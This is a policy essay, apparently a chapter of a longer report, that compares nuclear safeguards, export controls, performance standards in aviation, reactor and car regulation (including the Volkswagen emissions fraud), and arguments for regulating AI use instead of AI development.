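Rules on physical protection apply a similar idea to a different threat. Safeguards check whether a government is diverting its own material, while the government uses guards and fences to protect it from thieves and saboteurs. The IAEA's recommendations, revised in 2011, sort fresh material into three categories. The uranium figures again refer to uranium-235.

| Material | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
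|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g | More than 15 g |
| Uranium at 20% or above | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg | More than 15 g |
| Uranium from 10% to 20% | Does not apply | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg |
| Enriched uranium below 10% | Does not apply | Does not apply | 10 kg or more |

Operators should keep Category III material in an area with limited access, and Category II material inside a guarded perimeter with intruder alarms. They should keep Category I material in an inner area within that perimeter, where nobody should be able to work unobserved.

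The strictest category starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium, presumably because a thief could combine material from several thefts. Ordinary power-reactor fuel stays in Category III regardless of quantity, because a thief would still have to enrich it, which takes an industrial plant.

The grading works because enrichment and weight can be measured and are closely related to the danger. A regulator can apply the table without knowing what the owner intends.

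### Iran

Iran promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and it accepted safeguards on its nuclear material. It also enriched uranium to 60%, far more than ordinary power reactors need. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium on June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

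Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

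The inspectors also did not see a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and they had planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that had been among the targets.

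The situation had barely improved by late November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that a second war, which began on February 28, brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In the latest quarter, the agency had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the agency's board meeting on November 19, saying that no technical obstacle prevented inspections elsewhere.

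Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme.

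Iran is right that the bombing interrupted the inspections, and it has some reason to fear that revealing where the uranium is would invite another attack. But inspectors cannot tell whether a country is hiding uranium to protect it from bombing or to make a weapon. Iran's continued refusal to reveal the location therefore increases suspicion, much as Barnard and colleagues predicted for countries that kept dangerous plants under national control.

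Before June 2025, safeguards had detected what they were meant to at the plants Iran had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency knew roughly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, so other governments could debate how to respond without first having to establish that the stock existed. But safeguards did not prevent Iran from building up that stock. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit enrichment for peaceful purposes, and inspectors cannot confiscate material or shut down a plant. They can report a violation to the agency's board, but it is up to governments to stop it.

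Since then the agency has also largely lost the ability to detect a diversion. It had aimed to detect the removal of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by the November board meeting it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months. It estimates that converting such material for use in a weapon takes one to three weeks, although that assumes preparations that nobody has shown Iran to have made. The agency's 2001 glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, so in that sense Iran's refusal is already a warning. But the refusal alone does not show whether the uranium is buried under rubble, in storage or on its way to a secret plant.

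The strikes destroyed enrichment plants, which inspectors cannot do, but they also caused the agency to lose track of the uranium those plants had already produced. If inspectors return, they will have to compare what they find with the estimate from June 2025, and the bombing may make any shortfall very hard to explain.

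## Restricting centrifuges and other enrichment equipment

Inspectors had a good count of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, but Iran had by then done nearly all the work of making weapon material. Most of the effort in enrichment comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5%, the level used in ordinary power reactors, contains 19, so a plant removes most of the unwanted atoms long before it makes anything suitable for a bomb. The physicist Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a plant has done about 71% of the work needed for the level weapon designers prefer when it reaches 5%, and 97% when it reaches 60%.

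A plant that has spent a year enriching a stock of uranium to 5% would need about five more months at the same rate to reach weapons grade, while one that has spent a year reaching 60% would need about 11 days.

A country can do that first year's work openly, for peaceful purposes and under inspection, so other governments may have little time to react even with an accurate count. To get more time, they have to limit which countries have enrichment plants. The consultants who advised the US government in 1946 wanted to forbid national plants. Governments settled for restricting sales of the equipment, a milder input control.

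### What Iraq could buy

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply a country without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material, unless safeguards will cover the material (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide which equipment the rule covered. They produced a "trigger list", so called because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

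In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The group's own trigger list also covers technology, such as design information for a reactor. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's chair, pointed out that the treaty article covers neither technology nor ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses. He also noted that the group's guidelines are voluntary. They take effect in a country only when its government writes them into law and issues licences under them.

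For years the group did not restrict the industrial goods. It did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled goods for its nuclear programme, but arranging piecemeal controls with other suppliers took several years.

Iraq used the same gap. Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites while it worked on enrichment in secret, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that much of the effort had gone into buying goods that were not on the trigger list and using them to build items that were on it.

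Governments made two corrections. The first was a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The British government told Parliament in July 1992 that 27 countries had agreed on it (Hansard, 1992). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the first list at about 65 items and dates the new rules from January 1, 1993.

The other correction was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widened inspectors' access. It also requires governments that accept it to tell the IAEA which firms make centrifuge parts and what trigger-list equipment they have exported, so the agency can compare one country's sales with what another country reports owning. The version for European Union members, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), also covers imports of more than 10 tonnes of uranium a year for non-nuclear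 purposes. In the United States, private companies must report too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, firms doing civil fuel-cycle work in October 2008 had until December 1 to file a first report.

The protocol binds only countries that agree to it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

### A machine tool and its licence

The dual-use list includes industrial equipment, materials and measuring instruments. Governments could not ban trade in these goods, because factories everywhere need them, so they decide whether to allow each sale, mostly by looking at the buyer. Advanced AI chips are dual-use in the same sense but come under separate controls.

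Suppose a company wants to sell a computer-controlled machine tool to a foreign engineering firm that says it makes water pump parts. The company must first find out whether the machine is on the list, which depends on how accurately it positions its moving parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) specify that the machine and the measuring equipment must be kept at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test. The rule applies to second-hand machines as well as new ones. It also applies to a machine shipped inside a larger plant, if the machine is the main element and the buyer could remove it.

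This machine is accurate enough to be on the list, so the company applies for a licence. The guidelines set out what the licensing office should consider, and the right-hand column below gives examples of possible concerns about this sale.

| What the office asks | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the buyer's country belong to a non-proliferation treaty, with safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work? | It has nuclear plants that inspectors cannot visit |
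| Does the machine suit the stated job, and does the job suit the buyer? | Pump parts don't need such accuracy |
| Will anyone use it for an enrichment or reprocessing plant? | The delivery address belongs to a nuclear contractor |
| Has the buyer obtained goods illegally, misused them or been refused before? | Another government turned down a similar order last year |
| Could the buyer pass it on? | The country has weak export controls |

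The office should also obtain two documents before it approves the sale: the buyer's statement of the machine's purpose and location, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any copy of it will go to a nuclear explosive programme or to unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, it must also promise to ask for the supplier's consent before sending the machine to a third country. If the office still sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, it should refuse the sale. If it approves, the licence also covers the minimum information the buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine.

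These controls rely mostly on documents that the buyer supplies, and a dishonest buyer will sign them. The signature still has some value, because a false statement gives governments grounds to act later and to refuse the next order. But the licensing office can confirm that a machine is being used as declared, for example to cut pump parts, only if someone inspects it. WorldECR's *‘Legitimate differences’ fuel nuclear end-use confusion* (2020) reports that Britain and other governments have even disagreed about who the end user is, for instance when an exporter sends nuclear fuel to a company that fabricates it.

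A machine slightly less accurate than the listed ones would need no licence under the list alone, so the guidelines also ask governments to adopt catch-all clauses, which require a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive programme. National versions differ in how much the exporter has to know. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) includes a Czech law under which grounds for suspicion are enough to trigger the requirement. These clauses depend on exporters checking how their goods will be used, and a firm with a large order may have little incentive to check.

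The lists also need regular revision. The group agrees changes every year, but the IAEA officially publishes them only every three years, and each government chooses which date to act on. A newly listed item may therefore need a licence in some member countries but not others for a time.

### The Khan network

Governments first tried to control centrifuge technology through secrecy. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had an understanding from 1960 that they would keep the technology classified. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, still managed to take home centrifuge plans belonging to the European enrichment company Urenco. He later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private firms and middlemen.

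Export controls were suited to direct sales from a manufacturer in one industrial country to a customer in another. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes a shift towards brokers and transit ports in countries that are outside the suppliers' group and have little ability to police nuclear trade. Khan's network had worked this way years earlier. In 2003 American and British intelligence arranged for the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to be intercepted. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, which had then passed through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group.

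The UN Security Council addressed this gap in April 2004 by adopting resolution 1540. It requires every country, whether or not it makes nuclear equipment, to have domestic controls that keep nuclear weapons and related materials from spreading, including controls on exports and goods in transit. Unlike the suppliers' guidelines, the resolution is binding. But it leaves much to each government, because it calls for "appropriate effective" controls without listing the goods to be controlled or defining what counts as effective. The suppliers' guidelines add some pressure, since weak controls in the buyer's country are a reason to refuse a licence.

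### Kemp's objection

All these corrections assume that a country needs to buy something abroad. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, thinks this stopped being true decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could realistically cover. A secret plant would also be very hard to detect.

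Kemp's argument is mainly historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In his view, technology was a real barrier in the 1950s but became less of one in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what had been the state of the art. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts Kemp's count of states that built enrichment plants without outside help at 13 of 20. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts it at 14 countries and quotes Kemp's judgement that they used "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

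If Kemp is right, supply controls can't be the main reason so few countries have the bomb. He thinks motives matter more. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and never built a weapon, probably because good relations with the United States and other countries mattered more to them. Kemp would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats that make governments want a bomb, and into making the bomb a source of shame instead of status. He does accept that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and that controls make such weaknesses worse by making technology harder to buy.

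### Delay, cost and warning

Defenders of export controls can accept much of this. For them, the controls only need to make building a bomb slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed, not impossible.

An early study by the US government contractor Union Carbide, included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a small secret centrifuge plant, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. Later case studies in exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* found that enrichment had generally required more foreign help than separating plutonium, and that how much help a country received depended partly on how well suppliers enforced their rules.

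The strongest evidence on delay comes from countries that did get help. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's customers would often have been better off without him. The stolen plans were incomplete, did not explain the designers' choices, and described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow the plans, and by Kemp's estimate took six years to complete its centrifuge, while simple home-built programmes took two on average. Libya received used and broken parts. Iran realised that its first model was poor, but did not test one based on a new design until 2009.

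This is good evidence against buying from Khan but weaker evidence for export controls, and the two-year average supports Kemp's argument. A control that pushes a government away from bad foreign plans and towards a simple machine of its own might even speed up its programme. The average is biased, though, because it comes from countries that succeeded, several of them with strong engineering industries, and it measures the time to complete a machine, not to build and run a plant full of them. Montgomery adds that governments look for foreign shortcuts when they doubt their own engineers. A refused licence hurts those governments most, and Libya seems to have been one of them.

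The argument that controls give warning is stronger. Khan's customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies could tell from an order for those parts what the buyer was doing. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and they tracked the BBC China's cargo from the factory. Exposure of the network also revealed parts of the customers' own programmes, and what governments learned about the machines later helped them sabotage Iran's. A country that builds everything at home produces far fewer of these signals, which is Kemp's point about detection. But it still needs metals and machine tools, which many countries still import.

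Warning signs can also be mishandled or misleading. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested they were for centrifuges, and Montgomery thinks better handling of that clue could have constrained its programme. North Korea was making centrifuge parts itself, probably by 2009. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, which the US government cited before the 2003 invasion as a sign of a revived nuclear programme, but those tubes were for rockets.

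*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the known cases of proliferation as failures of export control, because materials and technology sold for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in them. This may overstate what controls can do, since it implies that stricter licensing would have stopped each country. Kemp seems right that a determined and competent government can get round them. Controls may delay less capable governments for a long time, and even a few years can matter if other countries use them to persuade the government to stop. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the ship was intercepted.

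### The bargain over civil technology

In return for these restrictions, Article IV of the treaty recognises the right of countries without nuclear weapons to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The suppliers' group presents its rules as part of that promise, arguing that a government will sell reactors more readily if it trusts the buyer not to misuse them.

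Many buyers disagree. The Non-Aligned states, the largest grouping in the treaty, called for that exchange and for strengthening the treaty in a "non-discriminatory fashion", according to a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 treaty review. The writer Foley says more bluntly that the treaty locks in a two-tier system of nuclear privilege. The complaint has some force on enrichment, because countries that built their plants before the rules tightened have kept them, sell fuel to the others, and belong to the group that decides what the others may buy. The group also favoured India in 2008 by exempting it from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, although India has never joined the treaty and its nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

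Those who already have enrichment technology are also still developing it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses an American plan to enrich uranium commercially with lasers. The possible profit was clear, but the risk that the method would spread was extremely hard to evaluate.

The economic loss to countries without enrichment plants is probably small. The same Academy study puts enrichment at no more than about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a country with a few reactors can buy enrichment for less than it would spend building a plant. The loss of independence is harder to dismiss. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use, the arrangement suppliers prefer. But Holdren lists fear of a Russian cut-off among the possible reasons for Iran's own enrichment programme, along with the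 wish for a weapon option. A guaranteed fuel supply would address only the fear of a cut-off.

Governments did not settle the argument at the treaty's review conference in May 2026. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four drafts and said, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026), that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy". The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, after disputes that included Iran's nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

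## When a rule on results works better

Export licences hold up honest buyers of machine tools along with dishonest ones. Most controls in advance also delay harmless projects, because officials have to examine every applicant to catch the few whose projects would do harm. Performance standards, such as a noise limit, sometimes avoid part of this delay.

### What control in advance costs

Some of the best measurements of the harm done by regulatory delay come from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and approve drugs sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe. The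 gain came from faster reviews, so it is a stronger argument for a well-staffed regulator than for no regulator.

The loss is harder to count when a company never makes the product. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs in the United States fell from about 40 a year to 16 after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. But the decline had begun before the law, and some of the drugs that never reached the market might have been useless.

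Requiring approval also favours companies that already have it. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design approval, which few newcomers could raise. Boeing could amend a 1967 certificate to cover the 737 MAX, whereas a new manufacturer would have had to meet current rules for the whole aircraft. Some of that advantage is deserved, because an old design has a long record in service.

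### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In the 1960s, American military aircraft flew faster than sound over several cities as a test. The sonic booms broke windows and caused a public outcry. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation.

In 1973 the FAA responded to complaints about sonic booms by banning civil supersonic flight over land, which limited speed rather than noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The ban was a reasonable substitute for a noise limit because speed was easy to check.

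The ban on supersonic flight over land treated quiet aircraft like loud ones, which left manufacturers with little reason to develop a quiet one. It is unclear how much travellers lost, since only two airlines bought Concorde even though it could fly at full speed over the oceans.

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise standard. The FAA proposed one on June 30, 2026. Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly at any speed if its boom raised the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom at cruising height raised it by 1.94 pounds per square foot, nearly 18 times as much.

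The proposal relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above. If the weather is right and an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, this difference bends its shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025.

An operator would still have to show the FAA in advance that its flights would stay within the limit, using measurements, modelling or another method the FAA accepts. It would then not need permission for each flight.

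The limit itself came from government research, mainly NASA test flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms in New England. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the FAA also relied on manufacturers' statements, including some about whether the technique could work in regular service. Few people outside those companies can judge that yet.

Critics object to the measure as well as the evidence. *FAA拟解禁超音速客机*, a post on the Chinese blog NASA爱好者 (2026), cites Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, as saying that a United Nations expert group abandoned this pressure measure in 2014. His organisation thinks the measure does not capture how much a boom annoys people and that the limit is too lenient. The House of Representatives has passed a stricter bill, which would not allow any boom to reach the ground.

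The proposed limit leaves the means open in principle, but it could still favour the technique regulators had in mind and hold back a rival. The shape of NASA's experimental X-59 softens the boom instead of bending it away, and NASA plans to ask people on the ground how annoying they find the sound. The FAA would not allow such flights if the boom exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, even if the public didn't mind it.

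The 1973 ban remains in place while the FAA works on the new rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives August 17, 2026 as the deadline for public comments and June 2027 as the deadline for final noise standards. The FAA also has to set limits for take-off and landing. It does not expect any manufacturer to apply for a type certificate based on the first rule alone.

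### Small aircraft

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight up to 19,000 pounds. For decades it set detailed design requirements according to an aircraft's weight and engine type. These requirements worked while light aircraft were simple. When manufacturers began building high-performance light aircraft, the FAA added stricter rules for them, and some of those rules also applied to simple aircraft.

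The detailed rules also discouraged new designs. A manufacturer with an unusual feature needed special conditions, an exemption or a finding that the feature was as safe as the rules intended, and each of these took time. According to FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the prevailing view in the industry was that manufacturers could reduce the business risk of certification only by avoiding novel designs. An advisory committee also called the rules a major barrier to fitting safer equipment in existing aircraft.

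In August 2017 the FAA switched to performance standards. For example, it replaced 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment with one that requires markings that are easy to see and clearly indicate their function. The manufacturer still proposes a means of compliance for the FAA to accept, but most of the detail is now in standards written by a committee of manufacturers, regulators and other experts.

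The FAA expected the rule to bring $27.8 million in benefits and cost $3.9 million. It attributed only $9.9 million of the benefits to cheaper certification and the other $17.9 million to safety, which the rule was meant to improve partly by adding requirements on stalls and icing.

The change went badly at first. FAA staff and manufacturers told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that approvals could take longer than under the old rules (*Aviation Certification*, 2020). One company waited two years for the FAA to accept its means of compliance. Another had to produce ten times as much documentation as before, because nobody had set out which industry standard satisfied which regulation.

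Between early 2018 and September 2020, the FAA did not accept or reject any of the committee's standards, although the committee issued four updates. The agency had reassigned the person who coordinated its reviews of the standards, and it could not afford to send all the right experts to committee meetings. Some staff checked new designs against the old detailed rules to make sure they had not missed anything.

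The FAA has since written the missing guidance, and GAO now lists all seven of its recommendations as carried out. In March 2025 the FAA reported that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. It could not say whether the aircraft were safer, because too few were in service to show a trend.

The fall in approval times is encouraging, although it partly reflects how slow the first approvals were. The absence of special conditions is weaker evidence, because a broadly worded rule seldom needs them. Disputes over an unusual feature are instead about the means of compliance. The FAA also decided in 2022 to certify most air taxis as a special class outside Part 23, so the count excludes some of the most unusual designs.

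Rewriting the rules seems to have been worthwhile, but it has not made the regulator's job easier. With a detailed rule, an official can check a drawing against the text. Under a performance standard, the official has to judge whether an unfamiliar design achieves the required result, often by relying on a technical standard that the industry helped to write.

### Reactor licensing

The NRC wrote its reactor rules for large plants cooled by ordinary water. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that many newer designs do not fit those rules neatly. A reactor cooled by gas or molten salt might need numerous exemptions from requirements that make sense only for water-cooled plants.

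In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The rules, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. They are less prescriptive than the older rules, which companies can still use if they prefer (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). Designers can use risk analysis to work out what safety equipment their reactor needs. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but that forecast has not yet been tested on a reactor.

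Part 53 still requires approval in advance because, as with airliners, accidents are too rare to show in time whether a design meets its target. One NRC benchmark is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If all 94 American reactors only just met it, such damage would occur among them about once a century.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports 21 proposed rules, which officials expected to finish by November 23, 2026. The NRC completed the first major one in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). That rule lets companies use test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has demonstrated, provided they identify any differences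 that could affect safety.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new technologies and on the issues that matter most for safety. This is a sensible use of scarce experts if the NRC can tell in advance which issues matter most. There is reason for some caution, because Boeing and the FAA both treated a dangerous system on the 737 MAX as routine.

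### How much regulation raised the cost of reactors

Faster licensing would not necessarily make reactors cheap, because the application is a small part of the price. The larger dispute is about how much safety rules raised construction costs.

The physicist Bernard Cohen concluded in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that ever-tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, not counting inflation. He calculated that during the 1970s new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. Builders also had to redo finished work when the rules changed.

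Later research attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of American plants and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

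The two accounts overlap more than they appear to, because some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy regulators. Dividing the cost between rules and poor management therefore takes considerable judgement.

South Korea offers a partial check. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that the cost of building reactors had fallen there. The country had repeatedly built the same few designs. Critics replied that the Korean figures were unaudited and left out interest, a large expense on a slow project. If the figures are roughly right, they suggest that a country can license reactors in advance and still control costs, as long as the rules and the design don't change during construction.

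The most recent American example is the pair of reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in 2012, when the budget was about $14 billion. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. Regulation played some part, since Westinghouse, the designer, had to strengthen the outer building to meet a rule on aircraft impacts. But most of the overrun came after the licence, when the builders were working from incomplete plans and receiving badly made components. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

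Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, especially when requirements changed during construction. Performance standards might prevent some of that added cost, but they would not have fixed the problems at Vogtle.

### Two ways of checking cars

American and European governments both regulate car safety largely through performance standards. A rule might limit the forces on a dummy when a car hits a barrier at 35 miles an hour. The two systems differ in who confirms that a car passes. In the United States the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the safety agency later buys some from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. In the European Union a national authority must approve each model before sale, after an approved laboratory has run or witnessed the tests.

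The available evidence does not show a clear safety advantage from approving cars before sale. In 2015 researchers in Michigan and Sweden compared crashes involving cars built to European and American standards. European models protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while American models did better in rollovers. Because the study compared the standards, it could not isolate the effect of official approval.

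Death rates are even less informative. In 2023, road crashes killed about 12 of every 100,000 people in the United States and fewer than five in the European Union. But Americans drive much further, often in larger vehicles, and their roads are different.

Self-certification seems to work fairly well for cars, for reasons that don't apply to reactors. A crash test takes less than a second, and anyone with a laboratory can repeat it. If a model fails, the manufacturer can usually fix it, and most manufacturers can afford to.

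### Volkswagen

Emissions are an exception to American self-certification. The Environmental Protection Agency must approve each model before sale, and it approved Volkswagen's diesel cars, as European authorities did. In a laboratory test, the cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Every manufacturer knew the test's speeds and duration.

Volkswagen had written software to recognise that test from signs such as the car's speed over time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

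Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

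Approval in advance therefore missed Volkswagen's fraud but helped to end it. Lawsuits over lung damage could hardly have ended it, because no patient could trace an illness to one make of car. One study estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. Once American authorities had proof, Volkswagen paid them a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

Companies can also defeat the purpose of a test without breaking any law. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States began rating how well cars protect the driver when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side covered by the rating.

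If regulators cannot monitor compliance, firms may meet a requirement on paper but evade its purpose, according to work by Coglianese summarised in The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*. The remedy in both cases was a broader or less predictable test. Since 2017 European authorities have required new car models to pass tests on the road as well as in the laboratory, and in the same year the institute started rating the passenger side.

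A more detailed design rule might not have stopped Volkswagen from cheating, because its cars had working emission controls. Inspectors would have had to find the few lines of software that turned the controls down.

### Conditions that favour a rule on results

A performance standard is most likely to work better than a detailed rule when:

- **Someone can measure the result before serious harm occurs.** Microphones can record a sonic boom during a test flight, but nobody can observe a reactor for 10,000 years.
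- **The measurement closely matches the harm.** The FAA's pressure limit is open to dispute because it may not reflect how annoying people find a boom.
- **Designs vary or change quickly.** Detailed rules for simple light aircraft and water-cooled reactors suited newer designs badly.
- **The regulator can test products in ordinary use, in ways the company cannot predict.** Volkswagen's software passed the laboratory test and failed on the road.
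- **The regulator has enough skilled staff to judge unfamiliar methods.** The FAA did not at first have enough for small aircraft, and one company waited two years.
- **The company can correct a failure that tests discover late.** A manufacturer can recall a car with a weak seat belt.

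## Whether liability and rules on use would be enough for frontier AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which is far easier than recalling a car. Models can also do so many things that no detailed design rule could anticipate them all. For these reasons, many people in the industry want governments to regulate what people do with models rather than how companies build them.

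### The case for regulating use

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but it does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Governments treated the internet the same way. They did not regulate the protocols beneath email and websites, and held people responsible for what they did with them. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so Perault would have governments train prosecutors to handle such cases before writing new laws. Perault argues that rules based on the mathematics behind a model would not help convict anyone, and would be harder for a start-up to comply with than for a large company with dozens of lawyers.

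The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI models to electric motors. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) points out that the same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng argues that if manufacturers had to pay for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng was criticizing SB 1047, a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, that might have made developers liable if someone used their model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. In *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, Ng praises a federal ban on fake reviews because it does not target the makers of the models that can write them.

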